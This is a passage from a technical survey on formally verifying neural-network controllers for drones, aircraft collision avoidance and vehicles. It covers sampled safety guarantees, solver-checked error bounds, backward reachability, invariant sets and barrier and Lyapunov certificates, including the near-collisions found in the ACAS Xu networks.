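Something similar happened in practice on the vertical drone, where Lee and colleagues found that the original DeepReach converged to a solution that labelled nearly the whole state space safe. Its own controller failed in 81 per cent of those states.

A low average residual can be misleading even when the samples include the region where the residual is large. Errors in the equation accumulate along a run, so the run's error depends on the residuals it passes through, not on the average over all states. In high dimensions, a large residual inside a small box of states hardly changes the average, but it can make the value wrong at every state whose run goes through the box.

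A bound on the largest error would be enough for a guarantee. If $V_\theta$ is never more than $\delta$ above the true value, then every state with $V_\theta > \delta$ is safe. The remaining methods differ in how they establish this bound and how certain it is.

### Testing the learned safe set with samples

Lin and Bansal's method tests a learned value function and its controller by simulation:

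1. Choose a margin $\delta$ and let $S$ be the set of states with $V_\theta > \delta$ at the start of the horizon.
2. Draw $N$ states from $S$ independently.
3. Simulate the system from each one under the learned controller, and count the number $k$ of runs that fail.
4. Find a violation rate $\varepsilon$ that satisfies
$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \;\le\; \beta.$$

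Then, with confidence at least $1 - \beta$, a state drawn from $S$ in the same way is unsafe with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

The case with no failures shows why. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $S$ were unsafe, each sample would pass with probability below $1 - \varepsilon$, and all $N$ would pass with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Requiring this to be at most $\beta$ gives

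$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For a violation rate of 0.001 and a confidence of $1 - 10^{-6}$, the right-hand side is $13.8155/0.0010005 \approx 13{,}808.6$, so 13,809 clean runs are enough. This number does not depend on how many state variables the system has, which makes the test attractive in high dimensions. Raising the confidence to $1 - 10^{-12}$ only doubles the number of runs, but lowering the violation rate to 0.0001 multiplies it by about ten.

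*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, corrected the learned tube using a sampled bound on its error. Its method could certify only sets in which no sample failed, so a single failing state with a high learned value could force a large margin. The newer test tolerates failures, but they weaken the guarantee for a given number of runs. Keeping the same guarantee after one failure takes about 16,700 runs instead of 13,809. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent increased the certified set from 56 to 81 per cent of the state space.

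*Conformal prediction* attaches error rates to a model's outputs by ranking new cases against a set of test cases. *Scenario optimisation*, the source of the inequality above, replaces a condition on all cases with the same condition on random samples. Lin and Bansal applied both to the learned safe set and got the same inequality. They also prove that, in general, the common "split" version of conformal prediction is a case of scenario optimisation, so choosing one over the other does not strengthen the guarantee.

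Improving the learned values enlarges the certified set. For a rocket that must land without entering forbidden zones, no margin met a target of 99.99 per cent with the original DeepReach solution. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, with the heaviest penalty for values that were too high, and certified 19 per cent of the state space.

### What the sampled guarantee leaves out

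Even with a violation rate of 0.001, failures can be concentrated in one wide region. In nine dimensions, a box that spans 46 per cent of the range of every variable takes up $0.46^9$, or about 0.0009, of the total volume. If $S$ were the whole box of permitted states, the controller could fail everywhere in that smaller box and still meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. If real starts fall in the bad region 50 times as often as the samples did, a rate of 0.001 can become 0.05. This matters for a safety filter because it takes over near the edge of the safe set, where errors in the learned value are most likely to put a state on the wrong side. A test that samples $S$ uniformly therefore gives little information about the states in which the filter has to act.

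Disturbances are even harder to handle. Lin and Bansal's test assumes a plant without them, and they leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Without disturbances, the starting state determines the whole run, so one simulation per starting state is enough. With an adversarial disturbance, each test would have to find the worst one. If a trained network chooses the disturbance and misses the worst case, the controller looks safer than it is.

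### Sampling near the current state

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) reduces the first two problems by testing again during operation. Before the system runs, the method computes a coarse safe set. It simulates pairs of runs from nearby starting states and records how far they drift apart at each step. It then lowers the safety margin of every simulated run to allow for this drift. Both runs in a pair use the controls computed for the first, so the certificate applies to a fixed sequence of actions, whereas the controller in operation recomputes its action at every state.

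The coarse set leaves out many safe states. When the system is outside it, a second procedure places a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and runs simulations from random states in the ball. If any simulation fails, the procedure shrinks the ball until it excludes the failures, then tests the smaller ball with a new batch of samples. If a whole batch succeeds, the learned controller may act anywhere in that ball. Outside both the coarse set and the ball, a planning algorithm steers the system back towards certified states.

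A violation rate of 0.001 means more in a small ball than in the whole state space, because the states allowed to be unsafe fill a much smaller region. But the rate describes states drawn at random from the ball, so it doesn't guarantee that the system's current state is safe. Smith and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the final batch against a fixed ball, and they leave the whole cycle of shrinking and retesting to future work. Allowing for up to $M$ batches would multiply the chance of a false certificate by at most $M$ in each run, but the procedure runs repeatedly as the system moves. In simulated drone races with 12 state variables, drones using the method overtook an opponent safely more often than drones using the comparison methods, though the planner that takes over outside the certified sets is itself uncertified.

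### Proving the error bound

CARe replaces the samples with a proof. Suppose that, for every state and time in the region of interest, the network's value at the final time is within $\varepsilon_1$ of $l$ and its residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$. Then

$$|V_\theta(x,t) - V(x,t)| \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

This follows from adding $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$ to $V_\theta$. The new function is at least $l$ at the final time, and its time derivative is lower by $\varepsilon_2$, so the left-hand side of the equation is zero or negative everywhere. By a standard comparison theorem, the new function is therefore never below $V$. Subtracting the same amount from $V_\theta$ instead gives the lower bound. The states where $V_\theta$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$ therefore include every unsafe state, regardless of how the starting states are distributed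 and even under the worst allowed disturbance.

With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ m and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.05$ m/s, the margin is 0.06 m over one second and 1.01 m over 20 seconds. The bound assumes the worst residual at every moment of the run, so a large residual in one place loosens it everywhere. This is why CARe trains on the largest error in each batch as well as the average. The checked region must also contain all the relevant runs, because the residual bound has to hold along each of them.

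CARe checks the bound with an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether any values of some variables satisfy a logical formula. The solver, dReal, searches for a state and time at which either error exceeds its limit. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples around it, and the search starts again. The formula contains the whole network, its derivatives and the plant's equations. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so dReal works within a small numerical tolerance. A result of no violation is reliable, but a reported violation may be an artefact of the tolerance.

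In principle, a network verifier could do the same job by using branch and bound to search for the largest residual, since linear bound propagation can enclose the operations in the residual's formula. Another deterministic method, which Smith and colleagues wanted to improve on, simulates one run and uses a Lipschitz constant of the plant to bound all runs that start nearby. This bound can be very conservative because the allowance for differences between runs compounds from step to step.

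The example in CARe is a *double integrator*, a system with two state variables in which the control is a point's acceleration. A grid method solves this problem easily, but without a proven error bound. Sampled tests have certified learned values for a quadrotor with 13 state variables, but with an allowed violation rate of 1 per cent.

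## Can the analysis run backward from the states to be avoided?

Hamilton-Jacobi methods start from the failure set and work back to the states that lead there. Set-based tools can also run backward, for one fixed network and without a grid. For a single step, they compute the *backprojection set*, which contains the states from which the network's action takes the plant into the failure set. Repeating the computation with that set as the target gives the states that fail in two steps, then three, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the initial set, the closed loop is safe for that many steps.

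Working backward helps most when runs from the same initial set diverge. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. Every run is safe, but a forward tool that encloses all of them in one convex set also includes the obstacle between the two routes. The backward analysis proves safety because the states that lead to the obstacle lie outside the initial set. A forward tool could split the initial set instead, but the pieces near the boundary between the "above" and "below" starting states might have to be very small.

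### Solving for earlier states without inverting the network

An analyst can reverse a plant that has no network by changing variables so that time runs backward. A network can't be reversed this way, because different inputs can produce the same output. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and many weight matrices have no inverse.

Rober, Everett and How avoid inverting the network by using ordinary forward bounds in three stages:

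1. Ignore the network and find every state from which *some* permitted action leads to failure. This is the candidate region.
2. Bound the network's action over the candidate region, for instance with CROWN.
3. Solve for the earlier states again, allowing only actions within those bounds.

The result is sound because the candidate region contains every state that leads to failure. The bounds from stage 2 therefore hold at each of those states, so stage 3 cannot exclude the action the network takes there.

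Take the running example, $x' = x - N(x)/2$, with the failure set $x \le -1.25$. If the action $u$ may take any value in $[0, 1]$, failure after one step requires

$$x \;\le\; -1.25 + \frac{u}{2} \;\le\; -0.75.$$

This region overlaps the initial set $[-1, 1]$ in $[-1, -0.75]$. On the overlap, $N(x) = x + 1$, so the action lies in $[0, 0.25]$. Solving again with $u \le 0.25$ gives $x \le -1.125$, which is outside the initial set, so no permitted start can fail in one step. The crude forward interval from the start, $[-1.5, 1]$, could not prove this because it allowed the action 1 everywhere. The backward analysis only has to bound the action on the overlap, where it is at most 0.25.

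Repeating the last two stages improves the result. The network outputs zero everywhere below $-1$, so bounding it over $x \le -1.125$ leaves 0 as the only possible action, and the predecessors become $x \le -1.25$. This is the failure set, so further steps backward add no states, and the example is safe for any number of steps.

For a linear plant, stages 1 and 3 are linear programs. Two programs per state variable find its lowest and highest possible values, and the bounds for all the variables form a box. Replacing the set with a box at every step adds states that don't belong to it, as in forward analysis. Rober and colleagues therefore run another round of linear programs over several steps, which reduced this conservatism by up to 88 per cent in their tests.

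*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to nonlinear plants. The method encloses the plant's equations between piecewise-linear bounds and replaces the linear programs with mixed-integer ones, which restricts this version to networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. The analyst must also specify an operating region, because the failure set doesn't constrain how fast the system was moving beforehand, and without a speed limit the earlier positions could be almost anywhere.

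The earlier distinction between states that may and must reach a target also applies when the bounds allow several actions. The over-approximation for avoiding failure includes a state if *some* allowed action leads to the target, while the under-approximation for reaching a goal includes it only if *every* allowed action does. Suppose the example's goal is $x \le -1$ and the action is known only to lie in $[0, 1]$. Some action reaches the goal from any $x \le -0.5$, but every action does so only from $x \le -1$. The network takes $-0.5$ to $-0.75$, which is outside the goal, so it would be wrong to count $-0.5$ as certain to reach it. An earlier paper, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), gave a formula for the under-approximation, but the formula uses the "every action" condition and so can't produce the over-approximation needed for avoiding failure.

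### Hybrid zonotopes

An ordinary zonotope is convex, but the states that lead to failure may form several separate regions. A *hybrid zonotope* adds coefficients that can equal only $-1$ or $1$, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. Each choice of values for the binary coefficients gives one flat-sided piece, so $k$ of them can describe up to $2^k$ pieces in a single expression. The graph of an undecided ReLU consists of two straight segments, which a hybrid zonotope can represent exactly with one binary coefficient.

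*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute exact forward sets. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) computes exact one-step backward sets for ReLU controllers. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) over-approximates the backward sets for nonlinear plants and other activation functions.

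The analysis can avoid inverting the network by storing pairs of states, an earlier one and the later one it leads to. Restricting the earlier state to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the later state to the failure set gives the backward one. In the running example, the one-step pairs for $x$ in $[-2, 1]$ form three line segments joining $(-2,-2)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(0,-0.5)$ and $(1, 0.5)$. The later state is at most $-1.25$ only when $x$ is in $[-2, -1.25]$, so that interval is the exact set of predecessors.

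Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the pairs to *recurrent* networks, whose internal memory makes their output depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Each undecided neuron at each time step adds one binary coefficient, four continuous coefficients and three equations. Checking whether the resulting set intersects another requires solving a mixed-integer program.

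To limit this growth, the user sets how many undecided neurons the tool treats exactly, and the tool uses the triangle enclosure for the rest. It chooses the neurons with the largest triangles for exact treatment, where a neuron whose input lies in $[l, u]$ has a triangle of area $-lu/2$. Raising the limit never makes the reachable set larger, and the set becomes exact once the limit covers every undecided neuron.

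The test system is small, with two carts joined by springs and four state variables. One recurrent network with 4 memory units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates their controller. By the fifth time step, only 9 neurons were undecided. The exact five-step backward set from a chosen unsafe region identified every state in the initial set that leads to that region. These results apply to the network that imitates the carts, not to the carts' own equations.

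Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for proving safety, because the initial set is usually much smaller than the whole operating region and so leaves fewer neurons undecided. They recommend the backward sets for explaining a failed proof, since these sets show which initial states lead to failure.

### Combining forward and backward sets

FABRIC, a March 2026 method by Akinwande and colleagues, uses both directions. It runs forward from the initial set for most of the horizon and backward from the target for the last few steps. To prove avoidance, it checks that no forward set intersects the failure set and that the last forward set does not intersect any backward set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal. At least three quarters of the steps are forward, because backward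 steps usually take more computation.

For the over-approximation, FABRIC encloses the plant with OvertPoly's faceted surfaces and solves mixed-integer programs to find a box of earlier states. It then repeats the calculation over that box instead of the whole operating region, and stops after ten rounds or when a round shrinks the box's volume by less than 1 per cent. DRIP, a 2023 method by Michael Everett, Rudy Bunel and Shayegan Omidshafiei, introduced this repetition for linear plants.

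The repetition makes the backward sets much smaller. Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC's five-step sets with those from HyBReach-MILP, the mixed-integer method by Rober, Katz and colleagues. FABRIC's were about 3.5 times smaller in volume for the cart with the rotating weight, more than 40 times smaller for the unicycle and about 2,900 times smaller for the six-variable attitude benchmark. On the attitude benchmark, HyBReach-MILP's box filled 63 per cent of the operating region and FABRIC's filled 0.02 per cent. Part of the gap arises because HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit of 15 minutes per program.

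For the under-approximation, FABRIC draws samples from the over-approximation, uses them to propose a box, and runs a forward analysis to confirm that the whole box reaches the goal. This check makes the result sound even though the box is proposed from samples. BURNS, an earlier tool that Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented, found larger sets on the cart but no usable ones on the two harder systems.

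FABRIC's gains in complete proofs are in speed, but uneven. The table gives times in seconds for the largest controller on each system. FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, while a single forward-only run covers both.

| System | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoidance | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
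| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC proved either property alone more than seven times as fast as forward analysis alone, and both properties 3.7 times as fast. With the two smaller controllers, it proved both about 2.2 times as fast. On the attitude benchmark, FABRIC proved avoidance faster but took twice as long to prove both properties. The forward analysis here is OvertPoly's mixed-integer method, which solved far fewer problems than CORA or CLIPPER in the earlier comparison, so these results don't show that FABRIC would speed up a leading forward tool.

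The unicycle proof also requires the car to have slowed to a speed of 1 or less by step 47 of 50, where the two analyses meet. The car starts at 1.5, but the backward sets include only states in the stated operating region, which covers speeds from $-1$ to $1$. It is plausible that the car slows enough by then, since the goal requires a speed of at most 0.5.

### The ACAS Xu collisions

Backward analysis has been applied to ACAS Xu, whose collision-avoidance networks are the VNN-COMP benchmark described earlier. The networks compress an early version of a very large table of turn advisories to about a thousandth of its size. Researchers proved many properties of these networks, for instance that they command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that none of these proofs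 shows that the aircraft avoid each other.

Each proof concerns one output of one network, so it doesn't establish that the aircraft turns soon enough or far enough. The system issues a new advisory every second and switches between networks according to the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. A sequence of turns can therefore end in a collision even if each turn satisfies every proved property.

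Bak and Tran set out to prove safety under favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone carrying the system follows every advisory immediately. An advisory is either "clear of conflict" or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart. A near-collision means a horizontal distance below 500 feet at the same altitude.

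Bak and Tran avoided bounding the networks by quantising the state. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to fixed grid cells before running the network, so the controller gives the same advisory everywhere in a cell. The controller then behaves like a finite lookup table, and finding the advisory for a cell takes one ordinary run of the network, whatever its size or architecture.

The search starts by dividing all near-collisions into cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and counting the possible previous advisories and whether the altitudes differ, there are 1,267,200 of them. For each cell, the tool proceeds as follows:

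1. Assume which advisory was in force during the last second, and run the aircraft's motion backward for that second. The motion under a fixed advisory is linear and reversible, so this step is exact.
2. List the grid cells that the earlier states occupy, and run the network on each.
3. Keep the cells where the network really gives the assumed advisory, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from the surviving states until none remain or one lies beyond 60,760 feet.

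If no states remain for any cell, the quantised system is safe. A surviving state beyond 60,760 feet is the start of an encounter that ends in a near-collision. The tool then replays that encounter using the original networks, without rounding. If the replay is safe, the tool makes the grid finer and searches again.

The first search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the replays showed that the original system failed too. In one encounter, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113, close to the speed of sound at sea level. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the drone keeps turning, but the aircraft still pass within about 310 feet of each other.

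Another case is worse because the system causes the near-collision. A fast intruder approaches from behind, but the drone is already moving clear of its path. The system turns the drone back across that path, and the distance between the two aircraft falls to 254 feet. The recorded speeds and headings imply that they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the drone had flown straight.

Most failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the drone to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With the grid spacing halved in position and speed, they proved the quantised system safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But when they tested drone speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another near-collision in the original system, with the drone at 964. A near-collision also occurred with a slow intruder, flying at 390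 feet per second. The advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds beforehand, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from $-180$ to $180$ degrees. Bak and Tran consider that jump the likely cause.

The near-collisions are firmer evidence than the proof. Each one is a run of the original networks, and since the assumptions exclude sensor errors and slow responses, the system's own advisories are at fault. The proof applies only to the quantised controller, so engineers would have to fly that version to rely on it. The proof also covers the distance between the aircraft only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous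 time.

Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, and about 1,700 ended in a near-collision. The fastest drone among them flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882. When the altitudes differ, as in the failure at 964 feet per second, a random start leads to a near-collision only if the altitude change also happens at the right time. Another 150 million simulations of such encounters produced only about seven near-collisions, none with a drone faster than 343 feet per second.

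The lookup-table approach suits ACAS Xu because the system has five possible advisories and few state variables. Rober and colleagues note that the method does not handle controllers with continuous actions, such as a steering angle.

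## Can a finite-time bound be extended to all future time?

Bak and Tran's search needed no time limit because it ended when no earlier states remained. Most forward tools stop at a fixed horizon, so a proof for the cart-pole benchmark's 10 seconds does not cover any later time. A longer horizon still leaves later times unproven, and the excess in the computed sets compounds as the horizon grows. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that an adaptive cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

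### Why no method always succeeds

No algorithm can answer the question over unbounded time for every closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this by building networks that run programs for a *two-counter machine*, which has two counters that hold whole numbers and four kinds of instruction: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter unless it is zero, jump to a given line if a counter is zero, and stop. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it eventually stops.

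The state of the closed loop consists of the current line number $q$ and the two counters $c_0$ and $c_1$. Each pass through the network executes one instruction, and the plant copies the output into the next state. To execute the right instruction, the network needs a signal that is 1 when line $\ell$ is current and 0 otherwise. Three ReLU neurons are enough:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(q-\ell+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q-\ell) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q-\ell-1).$$

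Adding $a_\ell$ to a counter increases it only when line $\ell$ is current. $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_0 - a_\ell)$ subtracts one under the same condition, without going below zero. $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_\ell - c_0)$ equals 1 only if line $\ell$ is current and the counter is zero, which is the test a jump needs. The network contains a part for every line, and only the current line's part can change the numbers.

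If the failure set contains the states at the "stop" line, the loop fails exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether programs stop. The networks need only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and the loop needs only one starting state. Only the networks' width grows with the program. If the number of inputs may grow too, one hidden layer is enough, because seven passes through a wide layer can replace one pass through the deep network. The counters have no upper limit, but the problem would remain undecidable even if the state were confined to a bounded region. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved a similar result in 1991 for networks whose neurons output only values between 0 and 1.

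Violations are easier to establish than safety. For plants that switch between linear rules, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a step-by-step search eventually finds any violation that exists. If some sound method eventually proved every safe loop of this kind, running it alongside the search would decide whether each loop is safe, which is impossible in general. So every sound method leaves some safe loops unproved. It may still succeed on most loops that engineers build, since the theorem does not establish how common the unprovable ones are.

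### Sets that the loop cannot leave

An *invariant set*, which the closed loop never leaves once inside, can provide a bound for all future time. If such a set contains all the initial states and no failure states, no run ever fails. Checking a candidate set takes only one step of analysis, because if the loop maps every state in the set back into the set in one step, it also stays there on every later step.

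In the running example, the tight bound on the first step is $[-1, 0.5]$, which lies inside the initial set $[-1, 1]$. This one step is therefore enough to prove that the state stays in $[-1, 1]$ forever. The loose bound $[-1.5, 1]$ extends outside the initial set, so it only limits the state at that step. Starting from a larger interval doesn't help, because the crude analysis still lowers the left end by $0.5$ at every step.

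Sometimes even an exact analysis finds no invariant set because the loop actually drifts. If each step of the example adds a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction, repeated disturbances of $-0.1$ carry the state down from $-1$ without limit, since the network's action is zero there. The state stays at or above $-1.5$ for the first five steps but can fall below it on the sixth.

With sample-and-hold control, it is enough for the set to map into itself from one reading to the next, provided that the motion in between also avoids the failure set. The set of all states that have not yet failed is rarely invariant. For example, a vehicle 0.1 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s has not crashed but soon will. The analyst therefore needs a smaller set that excludes such states.

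### Iterating until the sets stop growing

A forward tool can find an invariant set from the sets it computes. If $X_k$ lies inside the union of $X_0, \dots, X_{k-1}$, every state in that union leads to a state in it, so the union is invariant.

The sets may also keep growing forever. *Widening*, which the Cousots introduced for loops in computer programs, forces the process to end. When a bound keeps moving, the tool moves it to infinity, or to the next value on a short list, and tests the enlarged set. In the crude analysis of the example, the lower bound keeps falling, so the tool replaces it with $-\infty$. The interval $(-\infty, 1]$ maps into itself, which proves that the state never exceeds 1, even with the loose bounds. However, the result no longer gives a lower bound on the state.

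Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, get a similar effect by using *template polyhedra*, flat-sided sets whose faces may point only in directions that the analyst lists in advance. For each direction, the tool solves a mixed-integer program that contains both the network and the plant to find how far the next states can extend. The method works in discrete time and requires a network that picks from a finite list of actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits them with the first technique for proving that a neural-network policy keeps a system safe for unbounded time.

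Cruise control shows why the directions matter. The car in front drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the network makes the car behind accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². Rectangles bound each car's position separately but not the distance between the cars, and the computed distance reaches zero. Octagons also bound sums and differences of variables, so they bound the distance, but they still bound the absolute positions too. These increase for as long as the cars drive, so the sets never close. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template that bounds the distance and relative speed but not the absolute positions, which allowed the sets to close.

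They trained several controllers for each system and allowed 300 seconds per proof. Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball. The bouncing-ball results below are for rectangles.

| System (state variables) | Proved safe | Average steps until the sets closed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball (2) | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact readings (6) | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
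| Cruise control, readings off by up to 0.05 (6) | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s (4) | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s (4) | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |

In the last row, 27 steps cover only 0.027 seconds of motion, yet the resulting proof holds for all future time. However, the proof is about the pole. Bacci and colleagues let the cart move to any position, so it could run off the end of a real track.

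They interpret the drop from 20 to 5 as controllers becoming unsafe when the readings are noisy. But their procedure can only prove safety or return an inconclusive answer, so some of the other 17 may be safe controllers with loose bounds. They also tried bounding the network on its own to find the readings at which it could choose each action, then using those ranges to analyse the plant. This failed on every controller, either because the bounds were too loose or because time ran out.

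### Barrier functions

An analyst can also describe the invariant set by a formula and check a condition at each state, without computing reachable sets. A *barrier function* $h$ is positive or zero on the proposed set and negative outside it. For a plant in continuous time with controller $\pi$, the condition that Li and colleagues give is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x) \quad\text{wherever } h(x)\ge 0,$$

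for some $\alpha > 0$. The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes along a run. The function may fall quickly when it is large, but it has to slow down as it approaches zero. Along any run, $h$ is at least $e^{-\alpha t}$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

For the vehicle that brakes before a wall, with no disturbance, take $h = p - v^2/2$, the distance that would remain after a full stop. Its rate of change is $-v(1-u)$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the condition becomes

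$$u \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{p - v^2/2}{v}.$$

At 3 m and 2 m/s, the controller has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. At the same speed with only 0.1 m to spare, it has to brake at 0.95 m/s² or more. The question about all future time therefore reduces to checking an inequality on the controller's output at each state.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ proves that the system settles at a chosen state as well as staying in a set. It equals zero at that state, is positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ on every step:

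$$V(x') \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

If the condition holds throughout a set $V(x) < \rho$, that set is invariant. If a disturbance can raise $V$ by up to $\nu$ on each step, the set stays invariant when $\nu \le \kappa\rho$, because $V$ is guaranteed to fall near the edge by at least as much as the disturbance can raise it.

In the undisturbed running example, $V(x) = x + 1$ measures the distance from the resting state $-1$. One step halves $V$ when $x$ is between $-1$ and $0$, and subtracts $1/2$ when $x$ is positive. The proportional decrease is smallest at $x = 1$, where $V$ falls from 2 to 1.5, so the condition holds on all of $[-1, 1]$ with $\kappa = 1/4$.

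Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN accept only boxes as input sets, but the set $V(x) < \rho$ is usually curved. Requiring $V$ to fall throughout a surrounding box $B$ is too strict, because the condition often fails in the corners. Li and colleagues instead have the verifier prove that, for every $x$ in $B$,

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl(V(x') \le (1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x' \in B\bigr).$$

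Branch and bound can discard a piece of the box as soon as either alternative holds throughout it. In continuous time, the verifier also has to bound the gradient of $V$, so it adds the gradient's formula to the graph of operations. Both sides of the condition approach zero near the resting state, so even a small error in a learned $V$ can violate the condition there. The continuous-time version therefore leaves out a small region around that state and proves that every run enters the region and stays there.

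### Learning the certificate

For most plants nobody knows a suitable $h$ or $V$, so engineers often train a second network to represent it, sometimes together with the controller. As with a learned value function, the training samples may miss states where the condition fails. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the chosen kind of network may also be unable to represent a valid function.

One remedy, which CARe also uses, is to add counterexamples (states that violate the condition) to the training data and retrain. Li and colleagues report that this often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They instead train on the verifier's bounds. Their method divides the box into pieces, computes a bound on the condition over each piece, and adjusts the weights to remove any violations that the bound does not rule out. It further splits pieces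 where violations are hard to remove during training. On a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, this produced a model that was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

That is a speedup on one small system. Certificates are also limited in what they can express. Manganaris and colleagues note that certificates mainly cover staying in a set and settling at a state or onto a path, whereas a robot's task may require visiting several places in order.

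### Reusing a proof about many controllers

Teuber and colleagues developed VerSAILLE to reuse invariant sets that control engineers have already found for some important systems. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists which actions are permitted in each state. A person uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever. The proof relies on an invariant set and uses *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for programs that mix computation with differential equations.

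A tool then turns the envelope into a formula that relates states to permitted actions, and a network verifier checks whether the network's action breaks the formula at any state in the invariant set. If it never does, the safety proof also applies to the network. The verifier examines a single pass through the network and does not need to track how the plant's state evolves.

The braking vehicle can illustrate this for a controller that holds its action between readings. While the vehicle brakes at a constant rate $u$, the margin $p - v^2/2$ falls by $(1-u)s$, where $s$ is the distance it travels before the next reading. An action is therefore permitted if

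$$p - \frac{v^2}{2} \;>\; (1-u)\,s.$$

Full braking is always permitted while the margin is positive. At 2 m/s with readings every 0.1 seconds, braking at 0.5 m/s² uses up about 0.1 m of margin between readings, so the network may command it only if more than 0.1 m remains. If the network's commands meet this condition wherever the margin is positive, the vehicle never hits the wall, however long it drives.

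The inequality contains squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic. It divides the question into regions with simple constraints, encloses the nonlinear constraints between piecewise linear bounds, and passes the results to the verifier nnenum. Each apparent violation belongs to a region where the ReLU network is linear, so an exact solver can test the original formula there and discard false alarms. For ReLU networks and polynomial constraints, Mosaic can in principle give the correct result for every such question.

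This does not contradict the undecidability theorem, because the envelope question is narrower than the safety question. A network that violates the envelope may still be safe, and a person has to supply the envelope and its proof.

### Vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on the vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that tell a pilot whether to climb or descend. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The analysis covered every input in the networks' range for an intruder in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

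Two of the eight networks, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed in about 20 minutes each. The "do not climb" proof depended on Mosaic's exact check, because the straight-line approximation alone produced false alarms. The other six networks failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network reverses this to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

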